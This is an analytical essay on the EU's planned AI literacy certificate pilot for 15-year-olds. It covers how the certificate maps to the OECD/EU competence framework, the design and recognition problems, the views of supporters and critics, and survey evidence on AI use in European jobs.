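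That consultation ran from 30 July to 8 September, mostly during the school holidays in much of Europe. The European Commission's *Commission launches Call for Evidence on new Education Package* (2026) invited input on basic skills, teachers and trainers, and digital education infrastructure. It mentioned AI under infrastructure, saying that systems had to adapt as AI became "more central to learning". None of the three descriptions mentions a certificate or the testing of AI literacy, so head teachers who replied had no obvious reason to say whether they wanted a certificate. The 2,000 people who commented on the review draft a year earlier were responding to a framework for teaching.

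Ministers backed the general aim on 19 November, when they approved conclusions on the need for people at all stages of life to have the skills to engage "critically and responsibly" with AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026). Council conclusions state a political position and are not binding, so they do not oblige any government to offer the certificate. The Commission had scheduled an education and skills summit for the following day to start implementing the package.

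### How much is settled

The Commission has committed to a pilot, a starting year and an age group. AFP, in Naharnet, gives the age as 15, while EUbusiness and CDE Almería mention only learners. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) reports that work on the certificate has already begun and that it will go to "successful" students. If that word is accurate, pupils will be able to fail, so the certificate will record more than attendance.

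The planned learning outcomes and assessment guidance have not been written yet. If the pilot starts in September 2027, the Commission has about ten months to write both, produce a test from them and find schools. The framework took 13 months to go from review draft to final text. A start in spring 2028 would still fall within the same school year and give the Commission much more time.

AFP, Xinhua and The Brussels Times do not say how many countries will take part, who will write and mark the test, who will issue the certificate, what it will cost or whether taking part will be voluntary. In practice it has to be voluntary for countries, since the EU cannot put a test on a national timetable. But a ministry that joins could make the test compulsory for its own schools, and a school could enter a whole class without asking the pupils, so 15-year-olds might have little choice about taking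 it.

The pilot's target age of 15 leaves open which classes would take part, because it does not correspond to a single school year. In countries where pupils repeat years, 15-year-olds are spread across several year groups, and some have already left general education for vocational training. PISA samples pupils by age, whichever class or programme they are in. A certificate based on lessons would more naturally go to a whole year group, including some pupils aged 14 or 16. The Commission may have chosen 15 because PISA uses it, which would also make it easier to compare the pilot with MAIL, the additional PISA test planned for 2029.

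### Four aims and five competences

The best public clue to the certificate's content is one sentence by Mînzatu. She told reporters that pupils would learn how AI works and how to check its answers, and that they would be able to "spot manipulation" and "know when to switch off". Each of these aims has at least one close relative in the framework:

| Aim | Closest competences | Fit |
|---|---|---|
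| Understand how AI works | Engage 2 | Good. Pupils explain how systems produce outputs and correct common misconceptions. |
| Check what AI tells them | Engage 3 | Very close. Pupils accept, revise or reject an output. |
| Spot manipulation | Engage 1 and Engage 4 | Good for persuasive apps and narrow recommendations, weaker for faked pictures and voices. |
| Know when to switch off | Manage 1 | Partial. Pupils decide whether a task calls for AI, but not how much time to spend with it. |

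The third aim can refer to two kinds of manipulation. An app can manipulate its user, for instance with streak counts and constant flattery, which Engage 1 covers directly. People can also use AI to manipulate others, for example by cloning a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money. The framework mentions fabrications and deepfakes, but none of its 19 competences is mainly about recognising them. Test writers who wanted to cover fakes would do better to build on Engage 3. Image and voice generators keep improving, so looking for flaws such as odd fingers will soon stop working, but the grandmother can still check by calling her grandson on his usual number.

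The fourth aim has a similar problem. A student who decides to write an essay without a chatbot has demonstrated the Manage 1 competence. If she then talks to an AI companion until two in the morning, this does not conflict with Manage 1, because no task was involved. In everyday speech, "switch off" surely includes ending that late-night chat, so test writers who worked only from the competences would leave out part of what Mînzatu promised. That part is also awkward to test, because most teenagers, including those who stay up all night with a chatbot, can probably write down that it is bad to do so.

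Together the four aims cover five competences. They leave out the other 14, which are all of Create and Shape, most of Manage, and the Engage competences on the environment, bias and ethics. The five they cover are mostly defensive. Pupils learn to understand, doubt, notice and stop, but do not have to make anything with AI or divide work between themselves and a tool. Making things with AI and dividing work with it are the parts of the framework closest to what an employer might pay for, especially Create 3, on directing generative AI, and Manage 3, on deciding which steps to hand over.

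Mînzatu described the plan to journalists in only one sentence, and the learning outcomes may turn out far broader. Still, the choice between a narrow and a broad certificate has practical consequences. A school could test most of the five competences on paper, with AI outputs that someone else has generated. Create 2 involves pupils generating something themselves, so a broad certificate would need devices, approved tools and a policy for pupils who refuse to use AI. Consent rules would also differ between countries, because EU data protection law lets each one choose the age, between 13 and 16, at which children can agree to an online service's use of their data. A 15-year-old can agree for herself in France but needs her parents' consent in Germany. Testing Shape in full would require teachers with some knowledge of computer science, whom many schools do not have.

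The narrow version looks more workable for a first pilot, but its weakness is the name. An employer could reasonably expect a school leaver with an "AI Literacy Certificate" to be able to get useful work out of AI, and a test of the four aims would not measure that.

### From a classroom task to a test

Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools* lists competences, learner expectations and classroom examples among the framework's contents. A certificate also needs an expected level at age 15, test tasks, a pass standard and rules for recognition across countries. The framework is a teaching guide and has none of these. The Commission's planned outcomes and guidance could supply the expected level and help with the rest.

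In the restaurant task for Engage 3, for example, pupils check an AI tool's recommendations for a visitor to their home town. Anyone adapting it for a certificate would first have to decide whether it is hard enough. The task is at the intermediate level, and at the advanced level pupils also have to justify their decisions. Either level could be reasonable for 15-year-olds. If the Commission picks the advanced level, pupils who can find every error but explain themselves badly may fail.

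The task relies on pupils knowing their own town, so it cannot be the same in Almería and Tallinn. The test writers could let every school use its own town, but some versions would then be much easier than others. Or they could invent a town and supply a map, opening hours and a few reviews. That would be fairer, but pupils would be comparing documents instead of using their own knowledge to doubt a plausible answer. The task would then be closer to a reading test, and nearly a third of the EU's 15-year-olds underachieve in reading. The writers would also need versions in up to 24 official languages, with errors that are equally easy to find in each.

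The framework's 57 tasks could not simply be reused for the certificate either. They are public, so pupils could rehearse them, and many have no right answer. In one task, for example, pupils walk to corners labelled "Human Only" or "AI-Supported", and the value is in the argument that follows. To mark such a task, markers in different countries would need to apply the same rules about which arguments earn points.

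The Commission also has to set a pass standard, including how to combine scores from different parts of the test. Suppose the test has one part for each of Mînzatu's four aims, with ten points apiece, and pupils pass with 24 out of 40. A pupil could pass with nine points for understanding AI, nine for checking it, six for knowing when to stop and none for manipulation. An employer or a parent would assume from her certificate that she can recognise manipulation. The Commission could instead require a minimum score in every part, but then one bad question on manipulation could cause many otherwise capable pupils to fail. It could also report the four results separately, with no overall pass. That seems the most informative option, though it fits badly with a certificate for "successful" students.

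The pilot also needs a rule on whether pupils can use AI during the test. Current models can answer almost any written question set for a 15-year-old, including questions about the weaknesses of AI, so pupils who take the test at home could earn the certificate by having a chatbot answer for them. Supervising the test in school would prevent most of this but would require rooms, staff and time. Alternatively, all pupils could use the same AI tool during the test and be marked on what they do with it. Such a test would suit Create 3 well but would cost more to build.

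Recognition comes last and may be the hardest to arrange. A school in Finland that receives a pupil from Romania needs a reason to trust the Romanian marking, and the pupil needs a reason to want the certificate. No one has yet announced a use for it, such as admission to a course or credit towards a school-leaving exam. Pupils may still want it for a job application or out of pride, but ministries have little reason to spend teaching time on a certificate without a clear use.

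### The European Digital Skills Certificate

The Commission has tried something similar before, with the European Digital Skills Certificate in its 2020 Digital Education Action Plan. The certificate was meant to show people's level of digital competence in a form that governments and employers across Europe would accept. The levels were to come from DigComp, the EU's digital competence framework for the general public. The Commission's Joint Research Centre studied the certificate's feasibility, and in 2023 the Commission began a pilot with a small group of member states, including France, Spain and Finland.

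Getting from the plan to a pilot therefore took about three years, even though DigComp was by then ten years old and already described proficiency levels for people of any age. For the AI certificate, the Commission has allowed 15 months between the framework's publication and the start of the school year in which the pilot begins. The new certificate is narrower and covers a single age group, which should save time. But the earlier case suggests that most of the work of creating a certificate remains after the framework is published.

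European Digital Credentials for Learning, a related EU tool, are further along than the AI certificate. They are electronic versions of diplomas, training certificates and certificates of participation, which the issuer signs with an electronic seal. Ireland's qualifications authority was running launch sessions on them in May 2026. The Commission could issue the AI certificate in this format, and a pupil who moved from Spain to Finland could then prove that a real institution had awarded it and that nobody had altered it. The seal would not show whether the test was any good, because an issuer can put the same seal on a certificate for watching a one-hour video.

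The Commission could write one European test, or it could set requirements and approve national tests that meet them. France's Pix certification might qualify. Pix is a public online service that assesses digital skills with a scheme that draws on DigComp, and French pupils take the certification at school in their last year of lower secondary education, when most are 14 or 15. Approving tests like this would respect national control of schooling and spare countries with a working system from running a second one. But a government could raise its pass rate by choosing an easier test, so the Commission would need to compare them. In a pilot, the Commission would probably learn more from a single short test in a few countries, because it could at least rule out different questions as the cause of any differences in the results.

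Private certificates are arriving in the meantime. In March 2026, Google launched its AI Works for Europe programme and said it would bring its professional certificate to the continent. That certificate is aimed at people in or near the labour market, so it does not compete directly for 15-year-olds. But a company that sells AI tools has little reason to award points for deciding not to use one, which the framework explicitly allows. This is one of the better arguments for a public certificate, provided that the test includes Manage 1.

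### Restrictions on social media

The EU plans to teach teenagers about AI while also pushing legislation to curb young teenagers' access to social media. When reporters asked about this on 5 November, Mînzatu insisted that the two were not contradictory, according to AFP. She argued that AI could strengthen tutoring and personalised learning, and that such uses had "nothing to do with the addictive algorithms of platforms".

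Her conclusion is sound, but her argument is a weak defence of the certificate. It defends AI as a teaching tool, and a pupil can earn a certificate in AI literacy without having an AI tutor. The framework also makes it hard to separate AI from platforms. It treats recommendation feeds as AI and devotes much of Engage 4 to them, and the advanced task for Engage 1 has pupils look for the same persuasive features in chatbots as in other apps. A homework chatbot can flatter its users and keep them talking, too. The certificate would have to cover addictive algorithms to teach pupils to "spot manipulation" properly.

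Countries often teach children about things they restrict for them. Pupils learn about alcohol in school, for example, years before they can legally buy it. If the law sets an age limit of 15 or 16, many pupils would take the test at about the time they could first open an account, which is a good moment for it. Teachers could not use live accounts with younger pupils, but they could use screenshots, as the task for Engage 1 already does.

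The Healthy Screens Pledge connects the two policies. According to CDE Almería, it will build on the Commission's 2026 communication on child safety online. EUbusiness reports that it will give schools, parents and pupils common tools and guidance on online safety, screen time and the balance between life online and offline. Manage 1 doesn't cover this part of "know when to switch off". It may fit better in a pledge than in a test, since parents can agree on a time to take phones out of the bedroom without anyone having to grade it.

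## What supporters and critics of the approach argue

Hardly anyone in this debate wants schools to ignore AI. Carl Hendrick attacks the review draft's definition in *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, but even he accepts that pupils need to understand AI and think critically about its uses. Supporters and critics disagree about whether to treat that understanding as a separate competence, with a common framework, an international test and now a certificate.

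### The case for the framework

The OECD and European Union argue that AI tools are already part of many young people's daily lives, and that without guidance pupils begin to rely on them in ways that weaken their reflection, perseverance and independent judgement. A pupil who lets a chatbot choose her topic, argument and sources may get a decent essay but very little practice in making those choices. The two bodies cite a 2025 study by Michael Gerlich that links the use of AI tools to weaker critical thinking. The link could run in either direction, though, since people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

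They also argue that schools lack a shared idea of what to teach. One school's AI lessons may consist of tips for writing prompts, and another's of a debate about robots. The review draft gave figures on this gap, which the German technology site heise reported in *Draft*. In a 2024 study, 49% of people aged 17 to 27 had difficulty judging AI's shortcomings, such as whether it can invent facts. Among those aged 12 to 17, 74% expected AI to play a significant role in their working lives, but only 46% thought their school was preparing them well enough.

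The broadest argument for teaching AI literacy is about Europe's economy and democracy. In June, Mînzatu called responsible use of AI essential to both and added that "it starts in our classrooms", according to The Brussels Times' *EU, OECD unveil AI literacy plan to redefine classrooms* (2026). In November she said almost the same about reading and mathematics. EUbusiness quotes her as saying that the decline in those skills "is about democracy and competitiveness". She may well be right both times, but because the argument supports AI literacy and basic skills equally, a head teacher cannot use it to decide which should get an extra hour.

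OECD staff members Piacentini and Vargas-Madriz explain the link to democracy in *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age*. They point out that internet users regularly come across false or manipulated information, and that generative AI and personalised feeds are quickly changing public debate. In *Shaping Future Success*, Mario Piacentini (2025) adds that AI systems have begun to outdo people in reading comprehension and image recognition, while other skills remain harder for them. On this view, schools have to know which skills remain harder for AI. That list keeps getting shorter, so a curriculum built on it would need frequent revision.

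Some supporters stress measurement. *Schools cannot teach AI literacy without a way to measure it*, an opinion article in The Hechinger Report, warns that without a measure nobody can tell who needs help, and that some communities will build real ability while others get shallow exposure. This is a good argument for a test like PISA, which samples pupils to assess whole school systems. It is a weaker argument for a certificate, which gives an employer information about one pupil but gives a ministry none about the pupils who never sat the test.

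The approach also has support among governments and foundations. In May 2026 EU ministers called for teachers to get the skills and support they need to use AI and teach about it, according to EPR's *Council of the EU Calls for Increased AI literacy of Teachers*. In Germany, the Stifterverband, an association of companies and foundations that funds education and research, supports the framework. It had a seat in the expert group and organised the feedback from German educators, so it knows the framework well but is hardly independent of it. It also handled the German translation, and its learning platform is now developing courses to go with the framework, as AI Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026) reports.

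### What the surveys measured

The final framework relies on four surveys for its picture of young people's AI use and of public demand for AI literacy.

| Survey | Who paid | Whom it asked | Result the framework uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Livity, 2025 | Google | Europeans aged 13 to 18 | 88% of those aged 13 to 15 and 96% of those aged 16 to 18 use AI tools for learning and creative tasks at least a few times a week |
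| Eurostat, 2025 data | The EU and national governments | EU residents aged 16 to 74 | People aged 16 to 24 are almost twice as likely as the whole population to use generative AI |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns on children's use of media | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | 72% have used an AI companion |
| Flash Eurobarometer, 2025 | European Commission | EU residents aged 15 and over | 63% agree that everyone must be AI literate by 2030 |

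The Google figures are the highest and the hardest to interpret. The teenagers used AI mainly for homework, research, translation and search. A 14-year-old who reads the AI summary above her search results and translates a song lyric in the same week might count as a regular user without ever having decided to use AI.

Eurostat's numbers are much lower than Google's. About 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the three months before the Eurostat survey, against 33% of everyone aged 16 to 74. That is hard to reconcile with Google's figure of 96% of 16-to-18-year-olds using AI several times a week. Part of the gap probably comes from Eurostat's narrower definition, and part from its older respondents, many of whom have left school. Still, the Commission's figure of 68% of teenagers is much closer to Eurostat's, and Google has an obvious interest in AI use looking normal.

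The Common Sense Media survey used a nationally representative sample, so it is fairly solid evidence about American teenagers. But the 72% includes anyone who had tried an AI companion even once, and only about half of all respondents used one at least a few times a month. About a third of the companion users had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI instead of a person, which is closer to what worries the OECD and the Commission.

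The Eurobarometer figure is different because it measures what people think everyone will need. Respondents could agree without having to give anything up or say what schools should teach less of.

Only Google, which sells AI, and Common Sense Media, which surveyed Americans, provide figures on AI use by 15-year-olds, the age group for the certificate. It still seems safe to conclude that most European 15-year-olds use AI in some form. None of the four figures shows that they do so without guidance, which is the other half of the claim. The best evidence for this is the 46% from the review draft, but it measures pupils' confidence in their schools rather than what the schools do.

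### A test before an agreed definition

Couture, Martini and Robertson (2025), three education researchers based in Canada, Italy and Britain, object in *Why we should be skeptical of the hasty global push* that the OECD decided to test media and AI literacy in PISA 2029 before it had received feedback on the review draft. Respondents had a few months to suggest changes to the competences, but the test would go ahead regardless. TeachAI (2025) was already promising "measurable competencies" a month before the draft came out.

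Couture and colleagues consider terms such as "AI skills" too vague to measure. They accuse the OECD of imposing one understanding of AI on school systems with very different cultures. They also expect the test to change schools whatever the results, drawing on Ben Williamson, who studies digital education. In his newsletter, Stephen Downes quotes Williamson as saying that the OECD "is no neutral actor when it comes to AI". Williamson thinks the results matter less than the activity the test prompts. For example, a ministry that fears a poor ranking may order new lessons, training and software in 2027, two years before its pupils sit the test, leaving less time for other subjects.

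The Commission and the OECD can answer criticism of the content fairly well. Before the draft appeared, the OECD promised in *New AI Literacy Framework to Equip Youth in an Age of AI* to hold a consultation that would fit the framework to diverse education systems. More than 1,200 people had taken part by November 2025, according to the AILit Framework website, and the drafters then cut the number of competences, added levels and toned down the praise of AI. Waiting also has a drawback, because pupils who were 13 when the draft came out will turn 16 in 2028, and many of them will leave general education soon afterwards.

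Couture and colleagues are less convincing when they doubt that educators could comment in an informed way before AI was widely accessible, since ChatGPT had been open to the public for two and a half years by then. But nobody has really answered their point about the order of events, and the certificate strengthens it, because the pilot will start before MAIL has produced any results. The Commission could reasonably reply that a pilot is the way to find out whether a test works, but that defence holds only if it is prepared to drop the certificate if the pilot goes badly.

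### CodeAI and the technology companies

Couture and colleagues also ask who would profit from more AI in education. Much of their suspicion concerns the organisations that helped write the framework.

*A Common Effort to Advance AI Literacy*, on the AILit Framework website, describes CodeAI as supporting the framework's development. The credits in the final text give it a larger role, naming it as the project's manager and drafter. CodeAI has relied on money from technology companies since it began as Code.org in 2013, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have been among its largest donors.

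TeachAI, which contributed ideas, is not independent either. Code.org launched it in 2023 with several partners, including ETS, whose report guided the framework's three levels, and ISTE, which had a member in the expert group. Couture and colleagues point out that TeachAI's advisory committee includes Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. Governments, international organisations and non-profits also sit on it. TeachAI and the consultancy EY produced the 2024 study behind the 49% figure. The framework's final text cites Microsoft in its definitions of generative and predictive AI.

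The industry was close to the work at nearly every stage, but that does not show that it skewed the result. The final text is not what one would expect from a company that wanted to sell AI to schools. Pupils learn that they may refuse to use AI, and they also compare its energy use and look for the tricks that keep people on an app. Most of the classroom tasks do not require them to use a generative AI tool themselves. Government representatives also had to approve the text, through the PISA Governing Board.

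Companies could also influence the framework in ways that are harder to see in its text. If a chatbot flatters teenagers to keep them talking, a government can teach them to notice the flattery, or it can forbid companies to design chatbots that way. Companies would presumably prefer teaching, which leaves their products alone and puts the work on the user. One of the framework's knowledge statements does call for people to audit and regulate AI, but Mînzatu's four aims for the certificate are all about what the pupil should do. The EU is, however, pursuing regulation elsewhere.

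CodeAI's role also seems at odds with the rest of the November package. The new consortium for digital services in schools is meant to "enhance European tech sovereignty in education", according to EUbusiness, and to help European education technology companies sell across borders, so European firms have a commercial interest of their own. The Commission could deal with much of the suspicion by listing CodeAI's donors beside its credits and by choosing writers with no such donors for the certificate's test.

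### Established subjects or a new literacy

Hendrick, who writes about the science of learning, asks what is distinctive about AI literacy and answers "nothing". He criticises the review draft's definition, which has barely changed in the final text. He argues that knowing how AI works means knowing mathematics, statistics and computer science, which schools already know how to teach. To create with AI, he says, pupils need to understand composition if they are writing and visual design if they are making pictures. The remaining part of the definition is "future-ready attitudes", which he thinks no teacher can plan a lesson around or assess.

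Hendrick bases this on the psychologist Daniel Willingham's claim that thinking critically about something requires knowing about it, so critical thinking is not a general skill that people can learn once and apply anywhere. For example, someone who knows no economics cannot do much with the advice to question a chatbot's answer about inflation. Hendrick also fears that AI changes too fast for any curriculum to keep up. He wants schools to teach established subjects well and stop adding literacies "until we can manage the first one", meaning reading and writing.

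Many computing educators would include more technical content than the framework does. Informatics for All, a coalition of European computing associations, wants every pupil to study informatics as a separate subject from primary school onwards. Its argument predates the framework but applies to it. A pupil who has trained a small image classifier and seen it label a husky as a wolf probably understands training data better than one who has only discussed it.

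Supporters of the framework can accept much of this. They too want schools to teach AI literacy within existing subjects. Hendrick's list of what pupils need includes how training data shape outputs and how pattern matching differs from understanding, and the framework's knowledge statements include similar points. The two sides mostly disagree about how deeply to teach the material and who should teach it. It is also unclear which established subject would cover the persuasive design of chatbots or when to credit an AI tool. Teaching computing in depth requires specialist teachers, whom many schools lack, and pupils are already using chatbots.

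Hendrick's argument counts more against the certificate than against the framework, because the writers of a general test cannot rely on what a class has already learned the way a history teacher using Engage 3 can.

He does, however, see real promise in classroom AI software that breaks a subject into small steps, gives immediate feedback and moves on only when the pupil has mastered a step. This is close to the tutoring that Mînzatu praised when reporters asked her about social media. The two agree more about teaching with AI than about teaching AI literacy.

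Others worry that particular subjects will be cut. While the Commission was preparing its 2023 proposals on digital skills, CESI, a confederation of independent trade unions, supported more digital teaching in *Digital education and skills* but warned against emptying curricula of history, politics and ethics. Those subjects help people recognise propaganda, so cutting them to make room for AI literacy could defeat part of its purpose. The Commission tells those who want basic skills to come first that its package already puts them first. Whether schools can teach both basic skills and AI literacy depends on teaching time and on how AI affects learning.

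### Teachers' unions, parents and the November plan

ETUCE, the main federation of European teachers' unions, has focused on who controls AI in schools. Two weeks after the Commission presented the package, ETUCE (2026) reported on a speech by its European director, Jelmer Evers, at a seminar in the European Parliament. Evers wanted teachers to have a central role in how schools introduce and govern AI, including a part in running the new consortium, and warned against weakening the EU's digital rules. The federation does not mention the certificate in its account of the speech. In a handbook for unions published on 26 November, ETUCE (2026) accepts that AI can support teaching and administration but raises concerns about workload and data protection.

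The unions have fought hardest over data protection. In its September statement *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the federation ETUCE urged governments to reject a leaked proposal to change the EU's data protection law. The proposal would recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for using personal data to develop AI, so the company would not need consent. A certificate test in which pupils type into a commercial chatbot would produce the kind of data that the unions want to keep away from AI developers, while a test on paper would not.

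The unions also want resources. In its response to the EU's Union of Skills strategy, ETUCE asked for a funded right to training for all education staff, along with better pay, working conditions and job security. Couture and colleagues describe similar strains in Canada, where nearly 80% of educators say they are struggling to cope and 95% worry that staff shortages are hurting students. They suspect that hopeful talk about AI distracts from such problems, a habit they call "AI realism".

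Critics counted ten direct mentions of teachers in the review draft and 442 of AI, to show how little it offered teachers. The count is weak evidence, because a document about what pupils should learn about AI will mention AI and pupils most often. The draft also presented AI literacy as a shared responsibility of the whole education system, according to heise, and the final text has a section on the role of teachers. The November package also addresses some of the unions' concerns. It calls for governments to give teachers a say in the use of AI and encourages them to invite teachers' representatives into a high-level group on education, though such an invitation would not itself give teachers time for training.

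Parents' organisations have so far been less visible than unions in the European debate. In South Korea, parents helped force the government to roll back an AI learning plan after just four months, amid a backlash that also involved educators and students (Taipei Times, 2026). That plan put AI-based textbooks into classrooms, so its failure is stronger evidence about teaching with AI than about teaching pupils to judge it. Parents may not care much about the distinction if AI literacy lessons increase screen time.

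A few critics defend not learning to use AI at all. James O'Sullivan, whom Williamson discusses in the comment that Downes quotes, has made a case for "AI illiteracy", arguing that most talk of AI literacy amounts to compliance, with people learning the tools only to avoid falling behind. The framework partly answers this objection by accepting refusal as an informed choice, but pupils must still learn about AI for their refusal to count as informed. The European Commission's education department holds in *Friend or foe?* (2026) that how pupils use generative AI matters more than how much they use it. It says the technology helps those who engage with it constructively and harms those who copy its answers without thinking.

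### Four questions that divide them

Some of these disputes are about values, such as how far companies should be involved in public education. Much of the rest depends on four questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Will jobs require AI literacy? The competitiveness argument assumes that employers will need what the framework teaches. If AI tools become so easy to use that nobody needs training, the case for the certificate rests mainly on democracy and on pupils' own well-being.
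2. Is the content accurate? The OECD and the Commission think they have found knowledge that will last. Hendrick thinks AI changes too fast for that, and a certificate based on outdated claims would reward pupils for believing them.
3. Can schools teach it, and can anyone test it at 15? Supporters treat AI literacy as an ability that pupils can carry from one subject to another. If Hendrick and Willingham are right, much of what a test picked up would be reading and general knowledge.
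4. Can schools afford it? The Commission and the OECD expect teachers to fit AI literacy into lessons they already give. The unions see a workforce that is short of time, training and colleagues, and those who want basic skills first would spend any spare hour on reading.

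## Will most jobs require safe use of AI?

The economic case for the certificate depends largely on the claim that most jobs will require people to use AI safely. This can mean that most workers will use AI, that most employers will ask applicants for AI skills, or that people without such skills will not get hired. In surveys from 2024 and 2025, between an eighth and a third of European workers used AI at work, and use is rising fast enough that a majority will probably do so by the early 2030s. Employers ask for AI skills in a far smaller share of job advertisements, and there is very little evidence that they reject people for lacking them.

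### Where the claim comes from

The politicians behind the certificate have hardly claimed in public that most jobs will require safe use of AI. AFP's report on Naharnet quotes Mînzatu's four aims for the certificate, and none of them concerns jobs. According to EUbusiness, the package as a whole reflects "changing labour market needs", which may not refer to AI. In June the European Commission wrote about the competences people need for a "digital and AI-driven society", and the ministers in the Council of the EU were concerned with all stages of life, not only work.

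The framework's main argument for teaching AI literacy is that pupils already use AI. The review draft came closer to claiming that most jobs will require safe use of AI, but the drafters later dropped its three knowledge statements about work.

Labour-market specialists have come closest to stating that most jobs will require safe use of AI. *Changing landscape of skills in the age of AI* (Bardak, 2026) reviews research on AI and skills for the European Training Foundation, an EU agency that helps neighbouring countries reform their training systems. The review concludes that "most workers will require the skills necessary to use and interact with AI" if they want to stay employable and keep some control over their work. It also describes the ability to understand AI tools and use them safely and ethically as a new basic skill.

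The review does not really test this claim, though. Its chapter on how AI changes the demand for skills starts by "assuming extensive use of ready-made AI tools by the majority of workers". That is a reasonable way to explore what such a future would require, but it means the chapter is not evidence that most workers will use AI.

The claim also has ties to the Commission, but it is not official policy. Commission staff contributed to the review, as did the International Labour Organization, UNESCO and two more EU agencies, Cedefop for vocational training and Eurofound for working conditions. The review carries the usual disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the views of the EU institutions. One contributor, Konstantinos Pouliakas of Cedefop, had appeared with an official from the Commission's AI Office in an online session on AI literacy and the future workforce (Milikic,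 2026, *AI literacy at work*). So the people who make the jobs argument have contact with those who make AI policy, although the announcement did not include the argument.

The European Commission (2025) made a similar claim earlier about digital skills. In its 2025 plan for basic skills, it wrote that 90% of all jobs require at least basic digital skills, but that only 56% of adults in the EU have them. The other 44% include pensioners and students, but also many people with jobs. Evidently, someone can hold a job that "requires" basic digital skills without having them. Perhaps a colleague fills in the online forms, or the person works slowly and makes mistakes. If AI skills become a requirement of the same kind, lacking them will make some people worse at their jobs without keeping them out of work.

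### How many workers use AI

Bardak brings together three large surveys of European workers.

| Survey | Whom it asked | When | Share who use AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedefop's AI skills survey | 5,342 employees in 11 EU countries | February to May 2024 | 28% |
| AIM-WORK, by the Commission and its Joint Research Centre | 70,316 people aged 16 to 65 in all 27 EU countries | 2024–2025 | About a third |
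| Eurofound's European Working Conditions Survey | 36,644 people in 35 countries, including all EU members | 2024 | 12% of EU workers (generative AI only) |

Most of the difference between 12% and a third probably comes from what the surveys asked. Eurofound asked about generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. The other two surveys asked about AI more broadly, which can include a translation program or the software that plans a driver's route. Some respondents will also have used AI without knowing it, and others may have called ordinary software AI.

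Later figures for generative AI are higher than Eurofound's. Eurostat reports that about 15% of EU residents aged 16 to 74 used it for work in 2025. Roughly three in five people that age have a job, so about a quarter of workers used it. The think tank interface, citing the Commission, also reports that nearly a quarter of European workers use AI for work tasks.

None of these figures is close to a majority, but current use is almost certainly higher. The figures are all at least a year old, and most of the fieldwork took place in 2024. Since then, companies have begun to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and office software increasingly comes with AI built in.

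Using AI at work can also mean using it very little. In Cedefop's survey, 63% of the people who used AI used it for their job, which is about 18% of all employees. The percentages in the table don't distinguish between a lawyer who drafts contracts with AI every morning and a teacher who once asked a chatbot for quiz questions, though it would be odd to say that the teacher's job requires AI.

Workers' use of AI varies a lot by country and kind of work. Cedefop found more of it in Belgium, Germany, France and Luxembourg than in Greece, Spain, Portugal and Poland. It is also more common in IT, finance and professional services, and in highly skilled occupations. Most jobs in Luxembourg could therefore require safe use of AI several years before most jobs in Greece do, and roofing may never require it. A 15-year-old who plans to become an accountant needs AI literacy for work much more urgently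 than one who plans to lay tiles.

Eurostat found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. Among large firms, the share was about 55%. These figures are better for showing the trend than for counting workers, because a bank with 10,000 staff where only the fraud department uses AI counts the same as a design studio where all twelve people use it all day. If the share of firms kept growing by 6.5 percentage points a year, it would pass half in 2030.

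Small firms may use AI more than Eurostat's figures indicate. Bardak cites a 2024 OECD survey of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries, in which 31% used generative AI, ranging from 24% in Japan to 39% in Germany. Only three of the countries, Austria, Germany and Ireland, are in the EU, which may account for some of the gap with Eurostat's figures. Owners who write customer emails with a chatbot may also be more likely to report using AI in a survey about generative AI than on a general statistical form about their firm's technology.

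### Workers whom AI manages

Many people also deal with AI at work without operating it. In the AIM-WORK survey, algorithms determined the order of tasks or the flow of work for 24% of EU workers. In Cedefop's survey, a digital system decided how one in seven employees should do some of their tasks, and 16–17% received instructions from algorithms or had algorithms monitoring or evaluating them. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 middle managers found that, on average, 79% of employers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain had adopted at least one such tool.

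Some of these systems are fairly simple software that few people would call AI. Still, a warehouse picker whose handset shows her which shelf to go to next follows an automated decision every minute. "Safe use of AI" hardly describes what she needs. She may want to know what data the system collects about her, whether its target allows for a blocked aisle, and whom she can ask to correct it. Shape 1, the competence of investigating a system's purpose and limits, would help her more than anything about prompts. None of the four aims Mînzatu gave for the certificate covers this directly.

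If these workers count, more jobs require some understanding of AI than involve using it. Their situation is also a better argument for teaching AI literacy to future tilers and drivers, many of whom will have little use for a chatbot at work.

### What employers ask for

Newspapers often report a shortage of "AI skills" without making clear whether they mean engineers who build AI systems or office workers who use them, two groups of very different sizes. Bardak reports estimates that AI specialists make up between 0.3% and 5% of total employment. The lower estimates count mainly people who develop AI, while the higher ones also include professionals who adapt it or use it intensively.

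Cedefop's survey suggests a figure near the lower end. It found that 28% of employees used AI, and about 5% of those users said they developed, programmed or maintained AI systems, which is 1.4% of all employees. The number may well double by 2030, but it would still be tiny. This work draws on mathematics, statistics and computer science, and a certificate in AI literacy does not prepare anyone for it, so a shortage of AI engineers is no reason to introduce the certificate.

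Job advertisements show similar demand for specialists. The OECD analysed online vacancies in 14 countries and found that fewer than 1% of those from 2022 listed skills in developing or working closely with AI systems. Most of that year was before ChatGPT's release, so the figure is out of date. A search for technical terms such as "machine learning" would also have missed employers who only wanted someone who could use a chatbot sensibly.

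General AI literacy is harder to find in job advertisements because employers tend to leave out skills they take for granted. An advertisement for a receptionist rarely asks for the ability to send an email, though the job requires it. A low share of vacancies that mention AI could therefore mean that employers don't need the skill or that they expect everyone to have it. The trend over time would help to show which is true. If employers begin to take AI skills for granted, mentions should first rise and then fall, while use at work keeps growing.

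Another OECD study, from 2024, looked at the skills employers want in the occupations most exposed to AI. In ten countries, 72% of vacancies in these occupations asked for at least one management skill and 67% for a skill in business processes, such as budgeting or administration. The OECD concluded that most workers in exposed jobs will not need specialised AI skills. The study offers less evidence on whether employers will want general AI literacy, but it suggests that a school leaver who is good at organising a project has a skill employers already ask for explicitly.

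### Whether people without AI skills will go unhired

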